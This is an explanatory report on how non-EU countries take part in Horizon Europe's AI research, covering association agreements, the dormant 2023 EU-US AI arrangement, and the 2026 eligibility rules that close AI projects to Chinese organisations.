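# Horizon Europe: international cooperation on AI research and research-security restrictions

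## How countries outside the EU take part in Horizon Europe's AI research

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, publishes calls for proposals, and groups of universities, research institutes and companies compete for grants. The budget is EUR 93.5 billion, the figure in *European Union and Australia successfully conclude Horizon Europe negotiations*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Older sources give EUR 95.5 billion. In *Globalising FP10*, a study from the Brussels think tank CEPS, Renda, Yeung and colleagues (2026) call the programme the largest public one of its kind in the world. Even so, it supplies only about 6% of public research and innovation money in Europe.

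### Where AI sits in the programme

The programme has three pillars. Pillar I supports outstanding scientists and pays for researchers to train and work abroad. Pillar III helps turn discoveries into businesses. Pillar II, the biggest at a little over EUR 52 billion, funds joint projects on societal challenges and industrial technology. It has six clusters: health; culture and society; civil security; digital technology, industry and space; climate, energy and mobility; and food, natural resources and the environment. Several clusters involve AI, since a hospital or farming project may well use machine learning, but much of the research on AI itself is in the digital, industry and space cluster, known as Cluster 4.

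About every two years, the European Commission issues a work programme that lists calls and the conditions for entering them. The current one covers 2026 and 2027 and is worth over EUR 14 billion. The Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Introduction* (2025) estimates that EUR 2,023 million of this, roughly a seventh, will go to topics that encourage the development of AI. A new call, "AI in Science", has about EUR 90 million for networks of research groups, automated scientific discovery and doctoral training. At least EUR 775 million more will go to AI in science through other parts of the work programme.

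These sums may overlap, so adding them together could count some money twice. The EUR 2 billion figure is also imprecise, because it covers whole topics that encourage AI development, not just the AI work within them, and leaves out projects in other fields that merely use AI methods.

### Research projects, innovation projects and the rule of three

Two kinds of project matter most here. A Research and Innovation Action (RIA) mainly produces new knowledge or tests whether a technology is feasible, up to a small prototype in a laboratory or a simulation. An Innovation Action (IA) is closer to the market and covers prototypes, pilots and large-scale demonstrations. For example, training a model to find cracks in X-ray images of welds and trying it on a test bench is work for an RIA. Installing the system in three working shipyards to see whether it stays reliable would be work for an IA.

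The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* contain the standard conditions for research and innovation actions (RIAs) and innovation actions (IAs). An RIA grant covers up to 100% of a participant's eligible costs. An IA grant covers up to 70%, except that a non-profit body such as a public university can still receive up to 100%. The two categories overlap, since both definitions include prototypes and demonstrations. The classification affects more than the funding rate, because some of the rules on who may take part also differ.

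For either kind, applicants normally need a consortium of at least three independent organisations, each from a different country. One must come from an EU member state, and the other two from member states or associated countries, which are countries that have an agreement to pay into the programme. All three must be beneficiaries, the organisations that sign the grant agreement and receive the money. A consortium may add any number of organisations from non-associated countries outside the EU, but these do not count towards the minimum. The project must have exclusively civil applications.

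### The ways in for an outsider

Any organisation in any country may take part in Horizon Europe unless the programme's founding regulation or the conditions of a particular call exclude it. Eligibility for funding is a separate question, and most of the detail in the rules concerns funding.

Association gives countries outside the EU the fullest access to Horizon Europe. In return for a financial contribution, an associated country's organisations take part on equal terms with EU ones in the parts of the programme that the agreement covers, according to *India clears path to join EU's €93b Horizon Europe research programme*, in The Brussels Times (2026). They can lead projects and receive EU grants directly. European neighbours mostly join the whole programme, while distant partners join only Pillar II.

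A country outside the EU can no longer lose or profit heavily from joining Horizon Europe, because its contribution is adjusted to the funding its organisations win. Under the two previous programmes, a country paid according to the size of its economy, regardless of how much funding its researchers won, and a government whose researchers did badly had to justify the loss at home. Renda and colleagues describe the present arrangement as pay-as-you-go, with a correction when payments and winnings differ by more than 8%. If a country pays EUR 100 million and its organisations win EUR 115 million, it owes an extra payment; if they win EUR 85 million, it gets a credit towards the following year. The United Kingdom has an asymmetric version, in which the refund starts only at a 16% shortfall.

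Political disputes can still disrupt a country's association. Switzerland had taken part in EU research programmes for decades when a wider dispute with the EU left its status unsettled, and from 2021 to 2024 Swiss researchers relied on national funding to stay in European projects. Switzerland regained full association only in November 2025.

Organisations in many low- and middle-income countries can receive grants without their governments signing an association agreement or paying into the programme. The European Commission's list of these countries includes Argentina, Malaysia and South Africa, but not Brazil, China, India or Mexico. So an Indian university is not automatically eligible for EU funding until India joins Pillar II. Times Higher Education reports that this could happen in January 2027 (*India set to join Horizon Europe in January 2027*, 2026). An applicant from a country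 still negotiating association is treated as coming from an associated country if the agreement applies by the time the consortium signs its grant.

Organisations from other countries, including most rich countries not associated with Horizon Europe, normally receive no EU funding. They can receive it if the conditions of a call make them eligible or if the body awarding the grant judges their participation essential to the project.

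Otherwise, an organisation can take part as an associated partner. It works on the project but does not sign the grant agreement, and it must cover its own costs because it cannot charge them to the grant. The term can be confusing, because an associated partner need not come from an associated country and very often does not.

### One project, three universities

In a hypothetical case, a Belgian university wants to build speech recognition for languages with very few recordings. A Finnish institute and a Spanish company have agreed to join, so the project already satisfies the rule of three. The call is for an RIA in Cluster 4 and has no special limits on nationality. The Belgian university would also like to include a Canadian, an American and a Kenyan university.

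Canada has joined Pillar II, so the Canadian university can do whatever the Finnish institute can. It signs the grant agreement, recovers up to 100% of its eligible costs from the EU, and could lead the project if the other partners agreed. It also counts towards the minimum number of partners, so the bid would survive if the Spanish company dropped out. Canadian taxpayers help fund the programme through their government's contribution.

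The United States is neither associated with Horizon Europe nor on the list of countries eligible for funding, and its 2023 arrangement with the EU did not change that. An American university would ordinarily join a project as an associated partner. Its researchers can share in the work, but the university or an outside funder has to pay for their salaries and computing time. Australian researchers have often been in the same position. Research Information's *Australia secures access to Horizon Europe from 2027* notes that they frequently needed separate domestic funding to take part. A consortium could argue in its application that its American partner is essential and should be funded, perhaps because it holds recordings that exist nowhere else, but it should not budget on that argument succeeding.

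Kenya is on the list, so the Kenyan university can be a beneficiary and recover its costs at the same rate as the Canadians. It does not count towards the three, because Kenya is not associated. It could in principle be the coordinator, since the beneficiaries choose one from among themselves, but Renda and colleagues found that institutions in low- and middle-income countries typically play secondary roles. They also found that only EUR 1 in every EUR 99 of Horizon Europe funding reaches organisations in those countries, and that 36% of the eligible countries have received nothing. They want more such cooperation, and their study was funded by the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity.

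These rules apply to ordinary calls, but Article 22(5) of the Horizon Europe Regulation lets the Commission limit a call to member states, or to member states plus countries it names, where the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security are at stake. Such a call could exclude even the Canadian university, despite Canada's association with the programme. AI is among the ten technology areas that the Commission lists as critical for the EU's economic security, so it makes sense for a foreign AI group to check a call's conditions first.

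### Openness joined to strategic autonomy

The power to close calls and the offer of association to distant countries date from the same time. The EU adopted the Horizon Europe Regulation on 28 April 2021. Three weeks later, the European Commission published *The Global Approach to Research and Innovation* (2021), a policy statement on how to use the new programme abroad. It replaced a 2012 strategy and tried to combine two aims that are in tension.

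One aim was openness. In the accompanying press release, *Europe's global approach to cooperation in research and innovation* (2021), the European Commission promised a research environment "open by default". The other aim was reciprocity, meaning that European researchers and companies should get comparable access and fair treatment abroad, including protection for their intellectual property. The approach drew on the idea of "open strategic autonomy", which means that the EU should be able to supply itself with crucial technologies and act on its own when it must, without shutting its economy to the world.

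The European Commission proposed a graded approach that would "modulate" cooperation country by country, going further with those that offered reciprocity and shared the EU's values. It wanted closer coordination of research spending with the United States, including on digital technology, and planned a joint task force on AI with India. It called China a partner on global challenges but also an economic competitor and a "systemic rival", and made further cooperation depend on progress towards a level playing field. It also planned guidelines against foreign interference in universities. The programme was to remain open as a rule, and closing a call under Article 22(5) was to be "exceptional and duly justified".

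A weakness of that formula is that no number or test defines "exceptional", so the balance between openness and autonomy depends on how often the Commission uses the exception, and in which fields. A programme could keep most of its calls open to partners and still exclude them from the technology they care about most.

The same strategy changed who could join. Association was at first for European countries. Renda and colleagues describe a scheme that started with a handful of countries in the mid-1990s, mainly close neighbours such as Norway and Iceland. Poland, Hungary and the Baltic states then used it to prepare for EU membership, and it later spread to the Western Balkans and the countries to the EU's east and south. Israel was the exception to this European pattern. In 2021 the Commission opened association to countries anywhere in the world that shared European values and had strong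 science, and it named six with which it might explore the idea: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand.

Five of the six have since signed. New Zealand was first, in 2023, followed by Canada, Korea and Japan. Australia signed on 12 November 2026, as Eunews reported in *L'Australia entra in Orizzonte Europa, accordo con l'UE* (2026). Singapore was still negotiating in the spring of 2026. India, which was not among the six, concluded its talks in early November but has not yet signed. Renda and colleagues counted 22 associated countries in April 2026, not yet including Japan and Australia, with a combined economy about 60% the size of the EU's. With Japan, India, Australia and Singapore included, the partners' combined economy would be larger than the EU's.

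Some of these partners also compete directly with the EU in AI and semiconductors. Renda and colleagues think this helps explain why the EU has put more weight on research security, meaning protection against unwanted transfer of knowledge, foreign interference and misuse, and why it offers distant partners only Pillar II. Their study suggests the Pillar II limit may also exist because Pillar I often requires researchers to move to Europe and Pillar III exists to build businesses there. The limit affects AI research less than it might seem to, because Cluster 4 is inside Pillar II.

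The debate is now about how far to trust different partners, and there are three positions. The first is to build research ties with chosen partners, on the view that Europe gains more from pooling money and talent with like-minded countries than it risks by sharing results. The second is to restrict the riskiest partners, and the Commission has gone far in this direction by excluding Chinese organisations from almost all AI projects. The third is to keep research open and judge doubtful partnerships case by case, according to the institution and the work involved, rather than exclude whole countries in advance. These positions can be combined, as the Commission has been signing association agreements and tightening its exclusions in the same year.

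## The case for building AI research ties with chosen partners

People who favour research ties with chosen partners argue that AI research needs more data, talent and laboratories than any one country has, and that the EU should look for them in countries it trusts. They rarely give the partners' money as their main reason.

Officials give different reasons for these ties. When the EU and the United States agreed to cooperate on AI research in 2023, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, spoke of "common values and interests" and of using AI against climate change and natural disasters, according to the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023). Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for start-ups and research, made a more economic case when Japan signed up to Horizon Europe. She said that openness and cooperation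 were essential to turning research into innovation and innovation into prosperity, as Asaf reported in *Horizon Europe* (2026). Partner governments are frank about their own interests. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Signing of the Agreement for the Association of the Government of Japan* (2026) that it expected the agreement to bring Japanese companies and universities into European research networks and so strengthen Japan's science and technology.

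Renda and colleagues, at the think tank CEPS, make this argument most fully. They want the EU to define competitiveness by the strength of its whole network, and to treat associated countries as "force multipliers" even in AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. They argue that because AI research is expensive and may fail, countries that share the risk can attempt projects that each would avoid alone. Joint projects can also create de facto industry standards, which help the results spread. They add that the contacts tend to last, citing satellite navigation research in the 2002–2006 programme, where networks outlived the projects that had created them.

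The new partners' research budgets are big enough to matter. According to CEPS figures, Japan's government budgeted about EUR 62 billion for research in 2023, Korea's EUR 22 billion and Canada's EUR 9 billion. Together that is more than two-thirds of what the EU and its member states budgeted. Only a small fraction of this money will ever pass through Horizon Europe, so the totals indicate the size of the research systems the EU can now work with, not the size of a common fund.

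### The 2023 arrangement with the United States

The EU's most ambitious partnership on AI research was with the United States, which is outside Horizon Europe. In 2021 the two set up the Trade and Technology Council, where senior officials coordinated policy on trade, standards and new technologies. The council added joint AI research to its agenda at a meeting in December 2022. It said that experts would explore joint projects in AI and computing, and promised a pilot on privacy-enhancing technologies and synthetic data in health, according to the meeting's text as reproduced in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*.

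Less than two months later, on 27 January 2023, the US State Department and DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, signed the "Administrative Arrangement on Artificial Intelligence for the Public Good". It covered extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health and medicine, the electric grid, and agriculture.

The White House promised a "joint development model". A senior US official told reporters that the two sides would build models together while "leaving data where it is", VOA reported. American data would stay in the United States and European data in Europe, but the two sides would train one model on both. The reasoning was that more data, and more varied data, make a better model. The official gave electricity as an example, according to Carrier Management (2023). American and European grid operators both record how much power people use,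 where it comes from and how the load changes with the weather. A model trained on all of these records should help operators on both continents prevent power outages.

One way to do this is federated learning, which the German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* connects with the 2023 arrangement. Suppose a grid operator in Texas and another in Spain start with identical copies of a model. Each trains its copy on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a central server, which combines them into a new common version and returns it to both operators. The cycle then repeats, and the raw records never cross the Atlantic. Some privacy risk remains, because an attacker can sometimes work out whose data went into a system by combining datasets or looking for patterns. The two sides also have different standards for what counts as anonymous.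 These problems matter a good deal for hospital records but hardly at all for wind speeds, which may be one reason the best-documented work under the arrangement is about weather.

The arrangement committed the two sides to little, legally or financially. The *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (May 2023) described it as "expressing our intent to support collaboration". Neither side announced a budget, and existing agencies were to do the work with the money and staff they already had.

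### From milestones to a dormant council

As a modest first step, the two sides said in the same May statement that they would compile an internal catalogue of relevant research results and resources in the five fields. On weather, they would also exchange information on using AI in digital twins of the Earth, which are detailed computer simulations that scientists update with observations.

In June 2023, officials and scientists held a two-day online workshop on those digital twins. The agenda, in ECMWF's *US-EU workshop on AI/DT for Earth Systems collaborations*, included who could use which data, where the computing power would come from and whether the two sides could share software. According to Digital Watch's *EU-US workshop explores AI and Digital Twins for climate change adaptation*, the participants agreed that they needed a community of practice and broad collaboration on data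 and models.

The weather group then chose two test cases in early 2024, one of them on tropical cyclones in the Caribbean. *Use case 1*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), sets out the plan for that case. ECMWF and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), two of the world's leading forecasting organisations, would work together through Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a digital twin of the planet. The choice of region fitted the promise to share results with countries that lack their own forecasting resources. At a meeting in March 2024, though, the State Department was still looking for a timetable for bringing in a Caribbean partner, and the meeting notes (ECMWF, 2024) include the question of what technological level such a partner would need.

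In April 2024, fourteen months after the signing, ministers met in Leuven, Belgium. They reported "substantial progress" on weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction in the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). This progress consisted of "defining critical milestones for deliverables", and the ministers mentioned no finished model. Health and agriculture were further behind.

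Technical work continued that summer with a meeting on 14 August (ECMWF, 2024). European scientists presented Destination Earth's performance on Hurricane Beryl and the progress of their own AI forecasting system, and the Americans presented a separate project on AI and tropical cyclones. ECMWF lists first results for Beryl among the resources for the test case, and reports that its digital twin improved forecasts of tropical cyclones and heavy rain. That is a real scientific result, but it came from a system the EU was building anyway. The arrangement seems to have added a regular occasion for two agencies to compare their work.

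No jointly trained model is publicly known in any of the five fields. The Council stopped meeting after Leuven. PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, noted in March 2025 that at least one more meeting should have taken place by then. Its analysts described a scenario, already partly under way, in which the Trump administration would ignore the Council without abolishing it. Two months later, Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank* (2025) called the Council dormant. The German Marshall Fund commentary calls for "reviving" the arrangement's public-interest work if a planned US-EU dialogue on digital policy goes ahead, which suggests that the work has lapsed. The Commission has kept the idea but extended it to more partners. In a paper on AI and natural hazards, the European Commission (2025) used "AI for Public Good" to describe cooperation with "trusted partners" around the world.

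In fourteen months under a sympathetic administration, the agencies had got only as far as milestones. The later change of government in Washington surely finished the Council off, but it does not explain that slow progress. Some of the Council's other work did better in the same period. At Leuven, ministers said that an early-warning system for semiconductor shortages had already proved useful in watching the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. That system also rested on an administrative arrangement. It probably did better because officials can share market information as part of their normal jobs, whereas building a shared AI model takes engineers, computing time and funding for both.

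### Canada, Korea and Japan

Association provides funding, which the American arrangement lacked. Canada signed in July 2024, Korea in July 2025 and Japan on 30 July 2026. All three joined only Pillar II, and each gained access from January of the year it signed. Japanese teams have therefore been able to apply for grants since January 2026, which gives them only two years of a seven-year programme.

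The EU also has a digital partnership with each of the three countries. These political frameworks cover joint research, talks on regulation and contacts between industries. They help to choose research subjects, and Horizon Europe can then fund the projects. Renda and colleagues describe joint work with Korea on semiconductors through the Chips Joint Undertaking, a public-private partnership inside Horizon Europe. They also describe cooperation on quantum technology and calls on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. These technologies are close to AI, and AI depends on some of them, but a joint chip project is not joint research on AI models.

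The EU's plans with Japan are the most explicit about AI. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips*, the two sides committed at a 2026 meeting in Brussels to conclude a "Cooperation Arrangement" on AI research and innovation and on AI safety. They also welcomed Q-Neko, a joint project to combine quantum and conventional computing for uses such as materials science and satellite image analysis. Joint research on 6G is also under way, and Renda and colleagues mention plans to extend it to AI-powered networks.

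The planned Cooperation Arrangement sounds much like the American one of 2023, and on its own it might have the same result. But a Japanese laboratory that wants to act on it can now apply for a grant with European partners. It may also find it easier to share data. The EU and Japan have finished talks on extending an "adequacy decision" to cover universities and research. Such a decision is the Commission's formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. Once the extension takes effect, a hospital in Lyon and a university in Osaka should be able to pool some patient data directly, whereas the Americans and Europeans had planned to train models at a distance.

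### How much more do partners take part?

The best evidence that association changes behaviour comes from Canada. Canadian involvement in Horizon Europe proposals rose by around 300% compared with earlier years, according to Renda and colleagues. They attribute most of the increase to participants receiving grants directly instead of paying their own way. An interviewee called association a "game-changer". Early figures from New Zealand also show growth, with signed grants almost tripling between 2022 and 2024.

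These figures count applications, and across the EU fewer than one in six succeeds. The Canadian figure covers every field in which Canadians applied, so it doesn't show how many of the new bids involved AI. Canada also spent its first year as a member advertising the programme to academics, many of whom had barely heard of it. The rise began from a low base, which makes the percentage look more impressive, and the early surge in applications may not last.

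The study's design also limits what it can prove. In February and March 2026, Renda and colleagues held anonymous, in-person, semi-structured interviews with government officials and representatives of national research organisations, and combined them with official documents, national evaluations and academic work. This method is sensible for learning how association works in practice and what annoys people about it, but weaker for judging whether association is worthwhile, since many of the interviewees negotiate, manage or depend on it. Renda and colleagues themselves call the evidence fragmented and often qualitative.

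Supporters' most detailed example is the United Kingdom, which took part in the 2014–2020 programme as a member state and returned as an associated country in 2024. An evaluation for the British government found that papers from the earlier programme were cited more than the average British paper. This may be because international teams do better research, or because competitive grants go to strong groups that would have written widely cited papers anyway.

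For a time, Norway paid in more than its researchers won back, yet a national evaluation still found gains in research quality and innovation, and recommended staying in. It also recommended that the government set a target for winning more of the money back.

### What the money buys

Under the earlier programmes, a country could win much more than it paid in. Israel paid EUR 535 million into the 2007–2013 programme, and its organisations won EUR 875 million. If those totals were for a single year under today's 8% correction, Israel would have had to pay more once its organisations had won over about EUR 578 million.

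The correction makes joining safer, but it also weakens a popular argument for association, that a country might win back much more than it pays. If payments and grants roughly balance, most of the money behind a Canadian team is in effect Canadian.

In return for its contribution to Horizon Europe, Canada gets a common way of spending the money. A laboratory in Montreal and another in Helsinki can write one application, go through one evaluation and sign one grant agreement. Without association, each would normally need its own funder, and both funders would have to approve the same project at about the same time. If either refuses, the consortium can collapse.

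Countries can also work around this problem without full association. India has been co-funding selected Horizon Europe calls and earmarked 11 for 2023–24, in areas that included AI and robotics. In 2025, the EU–India Trade and Technology Council launched joint research on marine plastic litter and on making hydrogen from waste, with about EUR 41 million in funding. Singapore set up a national fund in December 2025 to help its researchers take part while it negotiated association.

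Australia's leading universities, by contrast, lobbied for association itself. They argued that staying outside cut researchers off from funding, data and infrastructure, and that the EU was already the largest foreign funder of Australian research.

### An arrangement or an association

The EU-India council is the same sort of political forum as the EU-US one, but it attached money to named research calls. The 2023 EU-US arrangement was probably weak because it had no funded call that a team could enter and no grant agreement to hold the team to its promises, rather than because it was informal.

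An unfunded arrangement does have the advantage of speed. The EU and the United States signed their plan less than two months after announcing it, while Singapore's association talks opened in November 2024 and were still under way well over a year later. An unfunded arrangement can also bring in public agencies such as NOAA, whose data and forecasting systems an ordinary university consortium could not supply. It may be enough for exchanging information or agreeing on priorities. As early as April 2024, however, Science|Business was reporting doubts about the Council's effectiveness and noting that it was only one of many international forums working on AI.

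Association suits research that takes years and needs paid staff, because a project that has its grant depends much less on whether ministers keep meeting. But the United States and Canada are hard to compare, since the United States had a change to a government hostile to this kind of forum and Canada did not. The measures of success also differ, as the Canadian evidence is about applications and the American disappointment is about finished models. Association has clearly made it easier for researchers to enter the same projects, but nobody has yet measured whether those projects produce better AI.

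Politics can also disrupt a paid agreement. Switzerland's status was unresolved for years, and the Commission has proposed suspending part of Israel's access because of the humanitarian crisis in Gaza. An associated country also pays for entry only to the calls that the Commission opens to it. Canadian representatives told Renda and colleagues that they still have to request access to sensitive calls, including some on AI, and that the delay puts Canadian teams at a disadvantage when European groups choose partners.

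## The case for restriction, and the rules that closed AI projects to Chinese organisations

Until 2026, a Chinese university could join a Horizon Europe AI research project on much the same terms as an American one, by covering its own costs. It now cannot join even at its own expense. The exclusion is meant to stop knowledge from leaving the EU. It saves little money, since Chinese organisations never automatically qualified for funding.

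### The Commission's argument

The European Commission gives its reasons for the restrictions in its rulebook for applicants, *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 15. General Annexes* (May 2026). Its argument begins in 2019, when the EU and China started work on a joint roadmap for science, technology and innovation, which was meant to set fair conditions for researchers and companies on both sides. The talks made some progress on research but very little on innovation, the stage at which results become products, and the Commission now describes a "persistent lack of progress" there.

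The Commission argues that Chinese laws and strategies have supported the unwanted transfer of European intellectual property when they should have deterred it. It cites Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for catching up in fields such as robotics and chips, and China's national security, cybersecurity and data security laws. It also cites civil-military fusion, the state's strategy for moving technology and expertise between civilian institutions and the armed forces.

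The combination matters more than any single item. The data security law gives Chinese authorities a say over which data may leave the country, so a European team could share its training data and find that its partner is not free to do the same. The national security law obliges organisations and citizens to assist the security services and the military, so a Chinese professor who intends to use a joint model only for inspecting bridges could hardly refuse if a military institute asked for it. If so, checking the professor's record achieves little, because the risk comes from the law. This is probably the best argument for excluding a whole country instead of vetting its universities one by one.

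AI makes the worry more acute. A vision model that helps a drone find damage on a bridge may need only a little retraining to find vehicles, and anyone who has the model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) can copy them in minutes. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, makes the general point in *The EU realpolitik turn in research cooperation with China* (2025) that the same technology now runs consumer devices and autonomous weapons.

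The EU's export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, also apply to academic research. But they work from lists, and they mostly exempt basic research and anything already public. Much of what partners in an AI project share, such as half-finished code or advice on why a training run failed, is not on any list. A funding programme can be stricter, because nobody has a right to a place in a publicly funded project.

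The Commission's case against universities with military ties also relies on the rule that Horizon Europe projects must have exclusively civil applications. This reason is getting weaker. Euresearch (2026), the Swiss advisory network for EU research funding, reports that two schemes of the European Innovation Council, the programme's fund for start-ups, now accept companies whose products have both civilian and defence uses. In a later newsletter, Euresearch (2026) says that the parties negotiating the next framework programme broadly agree to drop the civil-only clause. The Commission would then need another reason to exclude military universities, and an obvious one is that it will be less willing to have Chinese military engineers in European projects as those projects move closer to defence.

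The Commission reports some progress in talks on research and deadlock on innovation, yet the new rules of 2026 apply mainly to research projects. RIAs can extend to small prototypes, which reduces the mismatch a little, but they also include basic research. The Commission's case for the extension therefore has to rest mostly on civil-military fusion and the security laws, which apply to laboratories as much as to factories.

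### The university and espionage cases

The annexes cite laws and strategies, not the incidents that shaped opinion. CEIAS points first to RWTH Aachen, a leading German technical university, where investigations revealed continuing collaborations with Chinese institutions close to the defence sector. These included several of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that specialise in military applications of science. Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands came under similar scrutiny for dual-use research with military-linked Chinese partners.

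In April 2024, German authorities arrested three German citizens on charges of spying for China. The main suspect, Thomas R., had allegedly worked for China's Ministry of State Security since at least 2022, passing on information about powerful ship engines and helping to export high-power lasers illegally.

CEIAS does not link any of these cases to Horizon money, and the arrests were unrelated to AI. The Delft research covered "emerging and disruptive technologies", a label that often includes AI, but CEIAS identifies no AI project at Delft or Aachen. The cases are good evidence that Chinese institutions with military ties seek out European expertise, but only weak evidence that they gained it through Horizon Europe.

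A less dramatic but more relevant criticism is that Horizon Europe and its predecessor themselves funded projects in which some of China's top military-linked universities were partners, on subjects that included driverless cars and network security. Driverless cars depend heavily on machine learning, so these universities had a way into EU-funded work close to AI, although nobody has shown that they misused what they learned.

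Competition is also part of the case for restriction. CEIAS cites World Intellectual Property Organization figures that put Chinese spending on research and development at about $723 billion, close to the American $783 billion and far above Europe's roughly $410 billion. Given those figures, a European official might want to protect Europe's remaining technical leads even if no espionage had ever occurred.

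### From the 2023 ban to the present rules

In 2023 the EU introduced its first general ban, closing all innovation actions (IAs), the projects closest to the market, to Chinese organisations (Science Business, *Here's how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year*, 2026). Most research projects stayed open. In 2025 a draft of the next work programme proposed excluding Chinese organisations from the clusters for health, for civil security, and for digital technology, industry and space, and removing the Seven Sons from the programme altogether. Science Business described this as throwing China out of half of Horizon Europe.

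The Commission adopted the final version on 11 December 2025 as Decision C(2025) 8493, according to its *MSCA Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025). Under it, Chinese organisations can join a research and innovation action (RIA) only if the work programme lists that area as open. Previously, they could join any RIA from which they were not excluded.

A draft of the Cluster 4 programme, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 7. Digital, Industry and Space*, lists ten topics under the heading "AI Continent". Three are innovation actions (IAs), including one titled "International cooperation in AI", and seven are research and innovation actions (RIAs). The 2023 ban alone would have closed only the three IAs to Chinese organisations, while the present rules close all ten topics.

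The restrictions now have four layers:

| Who | Cannot enter | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any organisation established in China | Any IA | Article 22(6) |
| Any organisation established in China | Any RIA outside the listed open areas | Article 22(6) |
| Chinese public universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Any action in the main work programme | Article 22(6) |
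| Organisations elsewhere, including in the EU, under Chinese control | IAs in critical technologies, AI included, where the call says so | Article 22(5) |

The open areas include research on democracy, cultural heritage and social change, climate science, and much of the cluster on food and the environment. None is in Cluster 4. The "AI in Science" call belongs to a separate part of the programme, where the only open call is on nature and biodiversity, so its research projects are closed too. The open areas fit the subjects on which the EU and China still cooperate. In July 2026, *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* (Dang, 2026) cited Chinese state media reports of a joint research agreement for 2025 to 2027 on climate and agriculture.

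The nature call is also the only clear difference between the May 2026 text and the rules adopted in December. *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy*, by UKRO, the UK's research office in Brussels, lists the parts of the programme with open areas under the December rules, and the nature call is not among them. The Commission announced the call only on 29 September 2026, along with EUR 500 million of extra funding, according to The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda* (2026), so the list could hardly have included it. The May text agrees with Corvinus University's *Key Changes in the Horizon Europe 2026–2027 Work Programme* on MIIT universities and Chinese-controlled firms. The May and December versions have the same effect on AI projects.

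### Why the rules have two legal bases

Article 22(6) of the Horizon Europe Regulation lets the Commission add eligibility conditions to meet a policy requirement or to suit the nature of a project, including conditions on where an organisation is established. Such a condition can exclude a university in Beijing, but not a Chinese-owned company registered in Munich, because that company is legally German.

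To exclude a company because it is Chinese-controlled, the Commission needs Article 22(5), the security provision it also uses to limit calls to named countries. The conditions are stricter, since the reasons must be "duly justified and exceptional". This may be why the rule on Chinese-controlled firms is much narrower than the others and applies only when a particular call invokes it.

The bans on IAs and RIAs cover every role in a project, including unpaid associated partner, subcontractor and donor of equipment. Chinese institutions normally took part in unpaid roles, so exempting those roles would have left a large loophole. The Commission can still grant exceptions case by case "for justified reasons", but the annexes do not explain what counts as justified. The paragraph on MIIT universities has no exception clause.

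Russia and Belarus are the only countries that face a broader exclusion than China. Iran and North Korea are still on the list of low- and middle-income countries whose organisations qualify for EU funding, although sanctions rule out many of those organisations in practice.

### Four applicants

Suppose that a European consortium is preparing several AI projects and four organisations ask to join.

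Tsinghua University in Beijing answers to China's education ministry, so the MIIT rule does not apply to it. It still cannot enter any Cluster 4 AI project of either kind. It could enter an RIA in one of the open areas, where AI may well be the main tool. For instance, the food and environment cluster has an open area for environmental observation and digital solutions, where a Tsinghua group could in principle help train a model that predicts river pollution from satellite images. Tsinghua would normally have to cover its own costs. It might also join a coordination and support action, which funds things like networking and standards work. The bans on IAs and RIAs do not cover these actions, though an individual call may exclude outsiders.

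Beihang University, also in Beijing, is one of the Seven Sons and comes under the MIIT. It cannot join the river project or a networking project, or anything else in the main work programme. The subject makes no difference, so a Beihang ecologist is in the same position as a Beihang missile engineer. (The European Research Council and the European Innovation Council have separate work programmes, which these annexes do not cover.)

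The third applicant is a robotics firm in Stuttgart with a Chinese owner. Because it is established in Germany, it can join an AI research project as a funded partner, unless the call restricts foreign control. Whether it can join an AI innovation project depends on the call, and it will often be excluded. The German subsidiary can receive EU money for research that its parent company in Shenzhen may not even advise on for free. If the danger is that knowledge will flow to China, this looks like the largest gap in the rules.

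The rules close part of the gap for telecoms. Suppliers that the EU has assessed as high-risk, and any companies they own or control, are ineligible for projects marked as sensitive for European communication networks. The Commission put Huawei and ZTE in that category in 2023. A European subsidiary of Huawei therefore cannot join a marked project, even if it is an RIA.

The rules on China do not affect the American university, which can still join either kind of AI project as an unpaid associated partner. Apart from the lack of funding, its main obstacle is that some calls admit only named countries.

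The eligibility rules contain no exception for AI safety, so they apply to Chinese organisations such as Tsinghua and Beihang whether they study how to keep advanced models under control or work on facial recognition. The draft Cluster 4 programme includes a topic on frontier AI that is "safe and computationally efficient", but it is a research and innovation action (RIA), so it is closed to Chinese organisations unless the call's own conditions open it. A consortium could ask for an exception, arguing that both sides gain from safer systems. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that argument.

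### AI calls for named countries only

Calls restricted under Article 22(5) can also shut out countries that pay into the programme. Japan signed its association agreement in July 2026 but seems to have had no access to these calls for some months. In November, a Romanian grants news site reported that the Commission had confirmed Japan as eligible for a series of restricted Cluster 4 topics (Mugur, 2026, *Japonia, eligibilă în topicuri restricționate Horizon Europe 2026-2027*). At least two are AI research projects, one on decentralised and federated data processing for AI and the other an "innovation booster" for using AI in priority sectors. The series also includes a telecoms and cloud pilot and a topic on satellite technology. Australia was confirmed as eligible for certain restricted topics within days of signing, according to Mugur (2026), in *Entitățile australiene pot participa la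 topicuri restricționate din Horizon Europe 2026-2027*.

Each restricted call has its own list of countries, and the Commission can add countries to a list after publishing it. Switzerland belongs to the whole programme, but Euresearch's *Topic Preview* (2026) still warns Swiss applicants that call restrictions may apply.

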